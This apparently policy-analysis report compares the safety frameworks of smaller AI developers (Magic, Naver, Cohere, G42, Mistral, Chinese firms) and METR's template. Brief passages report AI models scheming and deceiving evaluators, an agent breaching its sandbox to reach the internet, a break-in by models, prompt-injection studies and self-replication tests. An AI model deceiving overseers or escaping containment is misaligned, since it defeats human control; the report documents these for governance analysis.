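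Magic's newest model, V5, has very probably passed the threshold. After a short period of reinforcement learning on mathematics, V5 solved 72% of a private set of competition problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65% of the same problems and Grok 4.6 solved 71%, and both score above 87% on LiveCodeBench. Mathematics isn't programming, but Magic wants to build the best model for coding and autonomous AI research, so V5 is unlikely to be very poor at code. V5 was still well behind GPT-6 Astra, which solved every problem, and Claude 5.1, which solved 98%.

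If V5 did cross the line, Magic had to run its evaluations or stop. It announced that it would now scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks, and it did not announce a pause. It may have run the evaluations privately. Magic had not released V5, so the public could not misuse it. But a thief can steal an unreleased model, and a company can use one to speed up AI research. Magic's policy lists that use as a danger, although it is the goal of Magic's business plan.

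In a footnote, Magic promises an updated policy that will cover conditions for release and safety requirements during reinforcement learning. These are sensible additions, but the old policy required working evaluations before substantial further development. Magic is also researching alignment training, meaning methods for making a model behave as intended, though this can't replace measuring what the model can do.

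The trigger can also fail for a technical reason. Magic points out that base models, which have had only their initial training, are so sensitive to the wording of a prompt that ordinary tests of them are unreliable. A company could finish an enormous training run, get a poor LiveCodeBench score and conclude that its model was safely below the threshold. But V5 needed very little extra training to pass 90% on the AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Its reinforcement learning used about 0.2% as much computing as its initial training.

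### Naver's quarterly evaluations

Naver's first framework, *NAVER's AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), covered misuse and loss of control, which Naver defined as AI causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species". For loss of control, Naver promised to evaluate frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published a few months earlier, used the same two numbers, while Anthropic's had used a fourfold increase. The match is fairly good evidence that Naver borrowed from Google DeepMind, because sixfold is unusual and was not in the Seoul commitments. However, Naver applied the sixfold increase to capability rather than effective compute. Effective compute can easily grow sixfold, but a model that answers 20% of a test's questions correctly cannot get six times better at it. Naver partly fixed this by adding that the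 amount of computing can serve as an indicator of capability.

It is also unclear whether the schedule ever applied to HyperCLOVA X, Naver's main model. The framework requires quarterly evaluations for "frontier AI", which has the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, but sets no evaluation schedule for "hyper-scale AI". Twelve days after publishing the framework, Naver described HyperCLOVA X in a single sentence as both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyper-scale generative model. "Hyper-scale AI" looks like the more accurate label under the framework's definition. Vals AI's ranking does not include HyperCLOVA X, so it provides no direct measure of the model's distance from the frontier.

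If the schedule did apply, about seven evaluations fell due before Naver replaced the framework in July 2026. Naver does not seem to have published any of them. It did have people who worked on safety. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* reported in April 2024 that Naver had run a red team since 2021. That month Naver held a public challenge in which participants tried to get harmful answers from language models. The challenge covered seven areas, including bias, disinformation and cyberattacks, but not loss of control.

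Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) omits the quarterly evaluations, the loss-of-control category, the example of biochemical weapons and the instruction not to deploy a high-risk system, all of which were in the 2024 version that Naver now calls a "Beta". The new framework covers services such as search and shopping agents, which Naver builds from its own and other companies' models. It sorts risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the wider AI service ecosystem) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination). A service in a high-risk field, as defined by South Korea's new AI law, gets an impact assessment before launch if it could seriously affect people.

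Much of this probably suits Naver better. A company that runs a shopping assistant for tens of millions of people has more reason to worry about fraud than about losing control of HyperCLOVA X. In March 2026 Naver also set up an AI Safety Center with a dedicated role across the company, and the board has the final say on safety matters. This gave Naver some internal capacity, though for different work from what it had promised in 2024. Naver gave no reason for dropping loss of control, a risk it had said two years earlier that it took seriously. Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reported the change as an expansion of scope from models to services, although it reduced the coverage of catastrophic risks.

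### Cohere's case against catastrophic thresholds

Cohere was more open about what it left out. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) says the usual approach is to set thresholds for severe risks that people expect to arise when models reach certain abilities. These risks include nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere argues that research on them is immature, and that many studies lack a clear account of how the harm would happen or a sound method for measuring it. Its main example is biology, where it says researchers looked at access to information, neglected the many later steps in making a weapon, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

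Those risks depend on its customers. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of several harms in a business setting. It considers a model that summarises job applications in a discriminatory way highly likely to cause serious harm. Malware could do more harm, but Cohere considers it unlikely because employers control what their staff do with company software. Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on each release. The company considers a model safe enough to launch if tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions.

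The argument has held up fairly well on biology. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet in a real laboratory and found no significant benefit on the core tasks, at least for models from mid-2025. Cohere overstated the gap in the research, since OpenAI had published a written-task comparison with 100 participants in January 2024. Still, a company with a small safety team may do more good by finding insecure code that a bank is about to run than by writing a nuclear threshold it cannot test.

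The weak point in Cohere's position is that poor evidence of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. Researchers are also learning to measure more of these risks. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models for self-replication and uncontrolled AI research only five months after Cohere had set such risks aside. The 2026 edition added a test in which the model has to replicate with limited resources. Cohere could correctly reply that success in an artificial test does not show how likely real-world harm is, but it also promised to follow what is measurable, which now includes more of these risks.

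Cohere's position is better supported on nuclear risks. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that AI may help attackers overcome barriers to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a plant. This warning is a reason to investigate, but it describes a possibility rather than a measured effect.

The framework has two further problems that do not depend on the state of the research. First, Cohere can only detect a regression on something it already tests. If a new model became able to help with a pathogen, it could pass every check, because Cohere would have no earlier score to compare. Second, the point about employers' controls does not cover everyone who can use the models, because Cohere has published the weights of Command R+ and Command A for non-commercial use and people can run them at home without those controls.

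Cohere could have made a better argument by saying that its models were far behind. Command A came out in March 2025, a month after the framework, and scores 35.1% in Vals AI's ranking, which includes no newer Cohere model. OpenAI's o3-mini, released that January, scores 71.5%. Anyone who wanted help with an attack had better tools available, so Cohere's releases probably added little danger. Outsiders can check this argument, and it stops applying when Cohere catches up. Cohere's argument that the research is immature has no such end point, and Cohere does not say what finding would change its mind.

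### Whether to promise less

A narrow promise that a company can keep is usually better than a broad one that it can't. Customers and regulators who read a broad promise may assume that somebody is watching for each danger it covers. If the company openly leaves a danger out, they at least know to look elsewhere for protection. A narrow promise also lets the company's few specialists become good at something, as Pritchett's work on overloaded governments would suggest.

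This defence only partly works for Cohere, because it had already made the broad promise. In Seoul it agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and it presented its framework as part of its industry commitments. A rule against regressions in bias and security tests is a poor substitute for such thresholds. Cohere came last in the ranking by Stelling and colleagues partly because of a choice about scope, but that choice conflicted with the commitment it had signed nine months earlier.

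Naver's decision to narrow its framework is harder to defend. The new version might be easier to carry out, but it doesn't mention that the 2024 version included plans to test for loss of control. A company that drops a promise should say so and explain why, and preferably say what would lead it to restore it.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies in roughly Cohere's position. It allows cheap tests while their models are clearly behind the frontier and adds expensive ones when a model crosses a threshold.

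A company that adopts METR's template may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risks if the model meets three conditions. It must score below the early-2024 frontier on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and well below leading models and human experts on tests related to particular dangers. The company must also not have specially trained it on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the cutoff scores blank but gives figures to help a company choose them.

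| Danger | Cheap test | Scores METR gives for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | ProtocolQA, questions about laboratory protocols | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 73.1%, human experts 79% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | BioLP-bench, finding mistakes in protocols | GPT-4o 20%, o1 33%, human experts 38.4% |
| Hacking | eyeballvul, finding flaws in code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1%, Claude 3 Opus 14.1% |
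| Automated AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

One or two engineers could run most of these tests. The company consults an outside auditor every three to six months. It also estimates how much more computing power its models would need to reach each threshold, and regularly gives its chief executive and staff a forecast of when that might happen. These forecasts are the main advantage over Magic's policy, because they give the company some warning before it needs the harder tests.

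If a model fails any of the three conditions, much heavier duties apply at once. The company must make a serious effort to bring out each dangerous ability, including by training the model further on harmful tasks, and try to show that the model still lacks it. It must repeat this for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and at least every six months. Before it trains a larger model, it must get an outside organisation to approve a written safety argument. It must halt frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities.

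Some of these duties are currently impossible for any company to meet. For example, METR asks for the equivalent of RAND's highest security level for a model that can automate AI research. A start-up that followed the template and succeeded in automating AI research, as Magic hopes to, would therefore have to stop. METR says that many details are placeholders, and that even these heavier measures may be inadequate for the most advanced developers.

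### The trouble with waiting

Waiting has advantages. Most small developers will never reach the frontier, so it would be wasteful for each of them to run a virology trial. A company that reaches it later can also use tests that others have built. Magic could use far more good tests of autonomous hacking today than existed when it wrote its policy.

But the staff and tests have to exist when the model reaches the threshold, and a company has little reason to pay for them earlier. A forecast helps only if progress is steady enough to predict. By Magic's own measurements, its training became 24 times more efficient between V4 in July 2026 and V5 in September. V5 used slightly less computing than V4, so effective compute rose about twentyfold in two months. METR's template calls for new evaluations at every fourfold increase. At Magic's pace that would be about once a month, so the four weeks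 allowed for checking security would end just as the next evaluation was due.

Magic had not always moved that fast. Between V2 in late 2024 and V3 in early 2026, its training became only 1.9 times more efficient. This unevenness is itself a problem, because a manager who looked at the slow period would have concluded there was plenty of time to hire.

A company that postpones its safety work tends to assume it will be bigger by the time the work is needed. That seemed reasonable when a frontier model required thousands of chips and hundreds of people. Magic now says it can match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro for about $500,000 of computing, less than the yearly salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Magic's largest run with its current methods cost about $4 million. Better algorithms have made training much cheaper, but they have not reduced the cost of supervising 153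 novices in a laboratory. A very small team can therefore train a dangerously capable model without ever being large enough to evaluate it.

Setting the threshold is difficult too. A fixed score becomes outdated, as Magic's did, and then nearly every new model crosses it and companies are tempted to ignore it. If the threshold rises with the best public models, a company that stays a year behind will never cross it, even when its models become more capable than the ones that first caused concern. METR's template combines a fixed general threshold with separate tests for each danger, which is probably the best compromise, but a company may update the scores whenever it likes.

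The promise to halt is supposed to make waiting safe, since a company that is late with its evaluations stops until it has them. OpenAI could leave its most important training idle for eleven days, but a halt of several months could end a start-up with one model and no product on sale. At Magic, the engineers who must report the score are also the ones whose work would stop. The promise would be more believable if it required evaluators to be in place well before the trigger. For example, Magic could have promised to hire two evaluators, or sign a contract with an outside tester, when a model reached 30% on LiveCodeBench. That would have cost little in 2024, and outsiders could have checked whether Magic had done it.

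## G42 and outside help: what a company can borrow

Magic, Naver and Cohere dealt with a shortage of specialists by promising less or by promising to do the work later. A company can also ask outside specialists for help, as G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, did for its Frontier AI Safety Framework. G42 published the framework on 6 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. In its announcement, G42 (2025) credited METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, with helping to shape the framework's governance and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI later scored G42's framework along with eleven others.

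The help worked on paper. In December 2025, METR counted only six companies whose frameworks had all nine of the usual parts: the three originators, Meta, Microsoft and G42. This is a little less impressive because METR had also drawn up the list of parts.

### Two thresholds and four paired levels

G42 set one capability threshold for biology and one for hacking. A model reaches the biology threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or could help design new weapons that do much more damage. It reaches the hacking threshold if it could automate powerful cyberattacks that might cause critical damage. Both thresholds are written as descriptions rather than test scores, so someone has to judge whether a test result meets them.

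In its press release, G42 also claimed that its framework had a threshold for autonomous decision-making. But G42's online summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. The company repeated the claim eight months later in almost the same words, so it probably copied the press release without checking the policy.

G42 first tests a model with public and in-house benchmarks. If the model scores lower than another organisation's model that is known to be clearly below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is also below the threshold. Otherwise it runs in-depth evaluations. G42 can therefore borrow test results as well as advice, which is a sensible way for a developer behind the frontier to save money.

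The shortcut is riskier for models with unusual training. METR's template for developers behind the frontier has a similar rule, but it excludes models specially trained on chemical or biological data. G42's rule has no such exclusion, although G42 acknowledges elsewhere in its framework that biological design tools need new safeguards.

A model that reaches a threshold needs a Deployment Mitigation Level, which protects against misuse by customers, and a Security Mitigation Level, which protects against theft.

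| Level | Deployment: what the safeguards should withstand | Security: what the protection should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary misuse | Nothing special; G42 may release the weights openly |
| 2 | A determined person seeking weapons advice or automated cyberattacks | Theft by criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups, which should be "highly unlikely" to succeed |
| 3 | Sophisticated attempts at misuse | Concerted attempts at theft with state support |
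| 4 | Concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Concerted attempts at theft with state support |

G42's security levels look more precise than they are. The third and fourth are nearly identical, but the third also covers "key algorithmic secrets", so the lower level protects more. The second already covers state-sponsored thieves, but RAND's scale addresses them only in its top two levels. G42's summary lists access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks for the second level, which would hardly stop a capable state.

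The top two levels also have no trigger yet. G42 plans to define higher thresholds only after a model reaches one of the current ones, so it would have to write the stricter rule just as it became inconvenient.

### Which parts resemble earlier texts

| G42's framework | Closest earlier text | What G42 changed |
|---|---|---|
| A board ensures that the framework is "designed appropriately and implemented effectively" | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer ensures that its policy is "designed and implemented effectively" | A committee replaces the single officer |
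| The board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board of directors approves them | Executives have the final say |
| An outside review each year of whether the framework is adequate | An outside review about once a year of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | Reviewers look at the document more than at conduct |
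| Weak safeguards restrict deployment and weak security pauses development | METR's 2023 account of the idea | Very little |

The first two rows are the best evidence of copying, because two passages on governance closely match Anthropic's policy in wording or structure. G42 could have taken them from Anthropic directly or through its advisers. The difference in the second row matters more than the resemblance, because Anthropic's directors could refuse to let its executives weaken the policy, while G42's executives approve changes themselves.

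The origin of the paired levels is less certain. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* already matched dangerous abilities with a range of safeguards, and the company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* still treats security and deployment separately. Anthropic also separated the two.

G42 may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, a useful addition of its own. A model can refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Arabic, so an evaluator who worked only in English could miss the problem.

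### What G42 has put into practice

G42 named the four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board when it published the framework, whereas xAI has not named its risk owners. The members were Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, and the heads of responsible AI and technology risk and the general counsel. But Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, G42's AI development company, so he ran a business that the board might have to restrain. By February 2026, according to Mid-East.Info (2026), Jackson had become G42's chief AI officer and Fabrice Ciais was vice-president for responsible AI. It is unclear who sits on the board now.

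G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) came out in October, eight months after the framework. By then the governance board had been renamed and also covered sensitive uses of AI. A separate Review Committee could halt projects "in extreme cases". A project would not proceed if either body judged its risks too high and the developers could not reduce them. This stopping rule is clearer than xAI's, but G42 also made its Responsible AI Team responsible for signing off on projects, so it is hard to tell whose decision would stand if they disagreed.

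Other parts were still plans. G42 had written terms of reference for its top oversight body, the Executive Council, and called it "ready to actively engage", which suggests the council had not yet done much. G42 wrote that it "will conduct" annual external audits and planned to align with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But it had already given 92% of its full-time employees basic training on AI risks, ethics and the EU AI Act, and it had an anonymous hotline run by an outside company.

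The report does not seem to include any results from biological or hacking tests of G42's own models, or any completed external audit. In February 2025, G42 announced a public X-Risks Leaderboard to compare models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This tool was especially relevant because G42's framework depends on comparing scores. But in the October report's case study on evaluation, G42 described leaderboards for medical and Arabic models and did not mention this one.

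G42 therefore built a real system for ordinary AI ethics, but there is less evidence that it did the specialist work on catastrophic risk. This fits Nash and Howard's finding that a new policy has the most effect where a programme already exists.

G42 may have a stronger reason to build real security because it depends on American chips. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company release, G42 links the approval to trust between the UAE and the US and stresses its alignment with US export controls. G42 also plans to build compliance checks into its computing infrastructure. A government that can cut off a company's chips has much more influence over it than a summit declaration does. But export rules mostly concern who can use the hardware, so a company could satisfy them without testing a model for biological dangers.

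### Drafting, evaluations and red-teaming

Drafting is the easiest work to borrow. METR offers a complete template for free, and an adviser can help a company avoid leaving parts out. After the advisers leave, the company has to find people to do what the document says.

Some of those people can also come from outside the company. SecureBio specialises in biology, Irregular in hacking, Apollo Research in models that deceive their developers, and METR in autonomous work and AI research. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models. The UK institute offers a free software toolkit called Inspect, which lets a single engineer run many standard tests without building the software for them, though the engineer still has to notice when a low score means that the test went wrong.

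The government institutes have unusual expertise and do not depend on developers' fees, but a small company cannot get an evaluation from them just by asking. They have good reason to concentrate on the most capable models. In late 2024, for example, the two governments jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI examined DeepSeek's models in 2025 using weights that anyone could download. A developer of open models might therefore get a government evaluation without requesting one, but only after it is too late to withdraw the weights.

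Even evaluators a company invites may get little time. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025, and expected that more work would have drawn better performance from the model. An outside evaluator also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and preferably access to its hidden reasoning. A company may hesitate to share these, especially with an evaluator in another country.

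Few specialist evaluators publish prices, so a start-up can hardly budget for one in advance. Qualified people are also scarce. METR had only a few dozen staff in 2025, and the British institute had somewhat more than 100 technical staff. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted by METR, OpenAI promised outside evaluation only when it thought a release warranted it and "when available and feasible". That wording gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, but it also reflects a real shortage. If OpenAI cannot be sure of finding evaluators, a company the size of Magic should not assume it can hire them a month before it needs them.

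A paid evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be gentle with the client. METR avoids some of this pressure by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. Even an unpaid evaluator may get less access next time after publishing a harsh report.

Despite these limits, outside evaluations can give a company evidence it doesn't have. In 2025, xAI relied on outside assessments to conclude that its models were worse at hacking than human professionals. It would probably have learned less from another in-house benchmark.

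Red-teaming is easier to buy in bulk, because many people can attack a model at once. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that crowd-sourced attacks on AI models and found more than 60,000 successful prompt injections, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time against leading models. A company could buy thousands of such findings but have no staff able to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

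G42 has trained some of its own red-teamers. QudraTech, a programme for Emiratis, teaches red-teaming and data annotation. It had 130 annotators at work in October 2025, and 94% of its participants had no earlier experience with AI. They could be very good at finding abuse in Gulf dialects that a firm in London would miss, but G42 would need virologists to judge whether an answer about a pathogen was dangerous.

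Universities are another source of expertise. The National (2025) reported that a foundation set up with Microsoft would employ 15 research professors from Abu Dhabi's AI university. G42 describes the foundation as independent of its founders. That independence is good for the research, but it means G42 cannot count on these professors to test its next model.

### Security assessments and audits

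Security firms such as NCC Group and Trail of Bits can try to break into a company's systems and report what they find. The market for these penetration tests is much older than the one for dangerous-capability evaluations, so a small developer has more choice. But a test covers certain systems for a limited period. It doesn't cover changes the company may make the following week, such as adding a supplier or giving ten more researchers access to the weights.

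The value of a security test also depends on who plays the attacker. Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite called for expert red-teamers with a strong public reputation, while Microsoft planned to use outsiders "where appropriate". A two-week test by two consultants might be good evidence that a company can keep out ordinary criminals, but it is little evidence that G42 meets its upper levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states.

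Auditors check whether a company follows its rules. Schellman, an American audit firm, certified Anthropic's management system under ISO 42001 in January 2025. Such a certificate shows that a company has defined responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its work, but not that a model is safe. Anthropic's own policy similarly limited the outside reviewer to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review cannot detect means-ends decoupling because it does not assess whether the tests were any good.

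In February 2026, G42 also signed a memorandum of understanding with Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI governance. Such software can remind staff to complete a risk assessment and store the record for an auditor, but it can't provide expertise in biology or make executives accept bad news.

### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The three originators now want to create an organisation that could provide some of this help. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google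 are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) attributes the original proposal to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The founders had discussed possible chief executives but had not set out any enforcement powers. In late September they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

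No company beyond the three founders had publicly joined by then. Meta seems unlikely to join soon, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The founders modelled their plan on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA gets much of its power from the government. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the industry. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without government backing, the new body could end up more like Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme with no penalties.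 Bill Gates and others have said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

A list of certified auditors would help smaller companies that cannot judge an evaluator's competence. Common tests would let G42 compare its models with other companies' more reliably, and incident reports would let a start-up learn from OpenAI's mistakes.

The same standards could also burden smaller companies, because the founders would naturally base them on their own work, which involves large evaluation teams and constant monitoring. An audit that costs Google almost nothing relative to its revenue might take a large part of a start-up's safety budget. Certification could also worsen the shortage of evaluators at first, because the largest companies could reserve the few qualified ones. All of this could happen even if the founders acted in good faith. Meyer and Rowan expected powerful organisations to try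 to turn their own procedures into general rules.

FINRA partly addresses this problem by reserving seats on its board for small firms. The AI body could do the same, base its fees on revenue, and set lighter tests for models clearly behind the frontier. Until it publishes its membership rules and fees, smaller companies cannot know whether they will get a useful service or mainly rules written by their rivals.

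### Stopping a release and protecting the weights

Even a company that borrows everything else seems to need its own people to stop a release. The published frameworks mostly reflect this, and those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon give no outsider a veto. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept remaining risks. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Amazon leaves it to senior leaders.

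Outsiders can still give useful advice that influences a release decision, but the company makes the decision. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too much. Anthropic released a later version after further training.

A company could go further and outsource the authority to stop a release, by signing a contract that forbids the release until an outside evaluator approves it. METR's template for developers behind the frontier includes something close to this for companies about to train a larger model. For a start-up whose engineers all depend on the next release, an outside veto might be more credible than an internal one.

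But the outsider would be a second check. The company would still decide what evidence to share, and its executives could try to change the contract or find a more agreeable evaluator. An outsider would also struggle with emergencies. When OpenAI's agent gained internet access in September, a person began checking within about 18 minutes of the breach, which a committee that meets every quarter cannot do.

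A company can also rent much of what it needs to protect its model weights. Amazon encrypts stored models in its cloud, isolates computing clusters and requires engineers to use hardware security keys. A small developer would probably get better protection there than in its own server room. It could also pay a security firm to watch for intruders overnight.

The developer still has to decide which employees may use the weights and remove their access when they leave. Amazon may see an authorised engineer copy a large file, but it may not know whether the engineer had a good reason. The cloud company's own staff could also steal the weights. Anthropic's earlier policy therefore required the company to document how its models would meet the same security standard on a partner's systems.

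Other companies may in turn come to rely on G42's security, because it is a partner in Stargate UAE, a data-centre project with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

G42 has deliberately given up this protection for some of its own models. It and its partners have published the weights of several versions of Jais, an Arabic language model. Its framework allows this at the first security level, and publishing makes sense for a weak model. But Bengio and colleagues report that retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples can undo some methods of removing harmful knowledge. If G42 misjudged a model it had published, it could not get the weights back, and no outside security firm could help.

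## Mistral and Chinese developers: safety work with and without a published framework

G42's framework at least sets out when the company may publish a model's weights. Mistral and the leading Chinese developers publish the weights of much more capable models, and none of them seems to have a public framework. They still do some safety work. In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, weakened a model's hacking skills before anyone could download it. Moonshot also published the measured effect, which is more than some companies with frameworks have done.

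### Who has published nothing

Six signatories of the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had published no safety framework, according to METR's index. The Future of Life Institute found no framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek in its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) or, seven months later, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June. Reviewers for the 2026 index told Mistral to publish a framework. None of these companies seems to have published one since.

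Inflection and 01.AI are also among the six signatories without a published framework, but their omissions matter less because a company that no longer builds frontier models has little to put in one. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, and 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed in Seoul, so they have not broken a promise to publish a framework.

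Z.ai promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. Two years later, it had no public threshold for hacking when it released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. According to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026.

### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company, also signed in Seoul but missed the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit. On 6 October 2026, it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, and advertised it as the best open model for several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported on 29 October that the weights had been released. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help thieves as well as the bank. Mistral Large 4 may be far from OpenAI's Critical level, but Mistral has not said publicly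 how much hacking ability would stop it from releasing a model's weights.

Mistral's leaders are openly sceptical of the safety debate. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, told CNBC in September that the American debate had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). If Mensch meant incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, he has a point. But a rival's carelessness is no evidence that Mistral's own models are safe. Negligence is also easier to show when a company has published the standard it meant to follow.

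The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies. The institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk, and they criticised its weak results on safety benchmarks. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so it may do safety work that the reviewers did not see. The company doesn't seem to publish how many of its employees work on safety.

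Outside tests give some idea of Mistral's safeguards. Davies (2025) describes a report by an American AI security company on two of its models that handle images and text. The models gave detailed suggestions for persuading a child to meet an adult for sex, and for making the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. A security company has a commercial interest in finding such faults, and Mistral has released newer models since. But a basic check for dangerous chemistry before release should have caught the VX answer.

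Mistral may also have a framework that the public cannot read. It signed the EU Code of Practice in 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that the Code has signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas California's SB 53 requires companies to publish them.

It is uncertain whether this duty applies to Mistral Large 4, because it covers only models with "systemic risk". EU law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations in training is

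C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters at a time, so it would cross the line at about 34 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025, so Mistral's model could be on either side.

If Mistral has filed a framework, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, even if the framework is not public. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that this access is necessary but insufficient, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public list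 of such choices that each developer would have to fill in, without the Commission dictating the answers.

A confidential framework is also useless to anyone outside the regulator. A hospital that wants to use Mistral Large 4 cannot compare Mistral's thresholds with Anthropic's, and researchers cannot tell if Mistral weakens them. Mistral could fix this with little effort by publishing a version without the sensitive details.

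### What Chinese developers answer to

Chinese developers answer mainly to their government. Under rules from August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. The technical standard for the assessment is more precise than most frontier safety frameworks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

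The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern the content of answers, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company could meet the standard with a large team of content reviewers, without employing anyone who knows how to test whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Such a team is useful, but much of its work is different from the work a frontier safety framework requires.

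In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to create safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about what the models can do. The commitments did not require them to publish capability thresholds, so a company could sign without writing a Western-style framework.

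The closest Chinese equivalent of those frameworks comes from researchers. The state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk management framework in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release, and one that crosses the "red line" must not go any further. When the laboratory tested models that year, it found none past a red line and none past the yellow line for hacking, but today's Chinese models are much better at hacking.

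The idea is close to the if-then promise in Anthropic's first policy, and Chinese companies could use the document as a template, much as Western ones use METR's drafts. No Chinese developer seems to have published its own version, so there is little evidence that these companies copy either Western frameworks or the Shanghai one. They follow the state's rules, as DiMaggio and Powell's account of coercive pressure would predict, because they can't sell anything without complying.

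The Future of Life Institute considers this inadequate. Its reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, and they called it "complete passivity" to leave existential safety entirely to the government. That is a little harsh, since a company that obeys strict rules may protect the public better than one that writes ambitious rules for itself and ignores them. The criticism is stronger for risks that the state's rules barely cover, such as models that resist human control.

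Two of the companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, do some safety work of their own. The reviewers credited Z.ai with safety research built into its products, some ability to respond to incidents, and measures against threats from its own internal use of AI. Unlike Mistral, Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba has safety staff in the team that trains its Qwen models and a separate company-wide security team, and it discloses more than its peers about how often its models misbehave.

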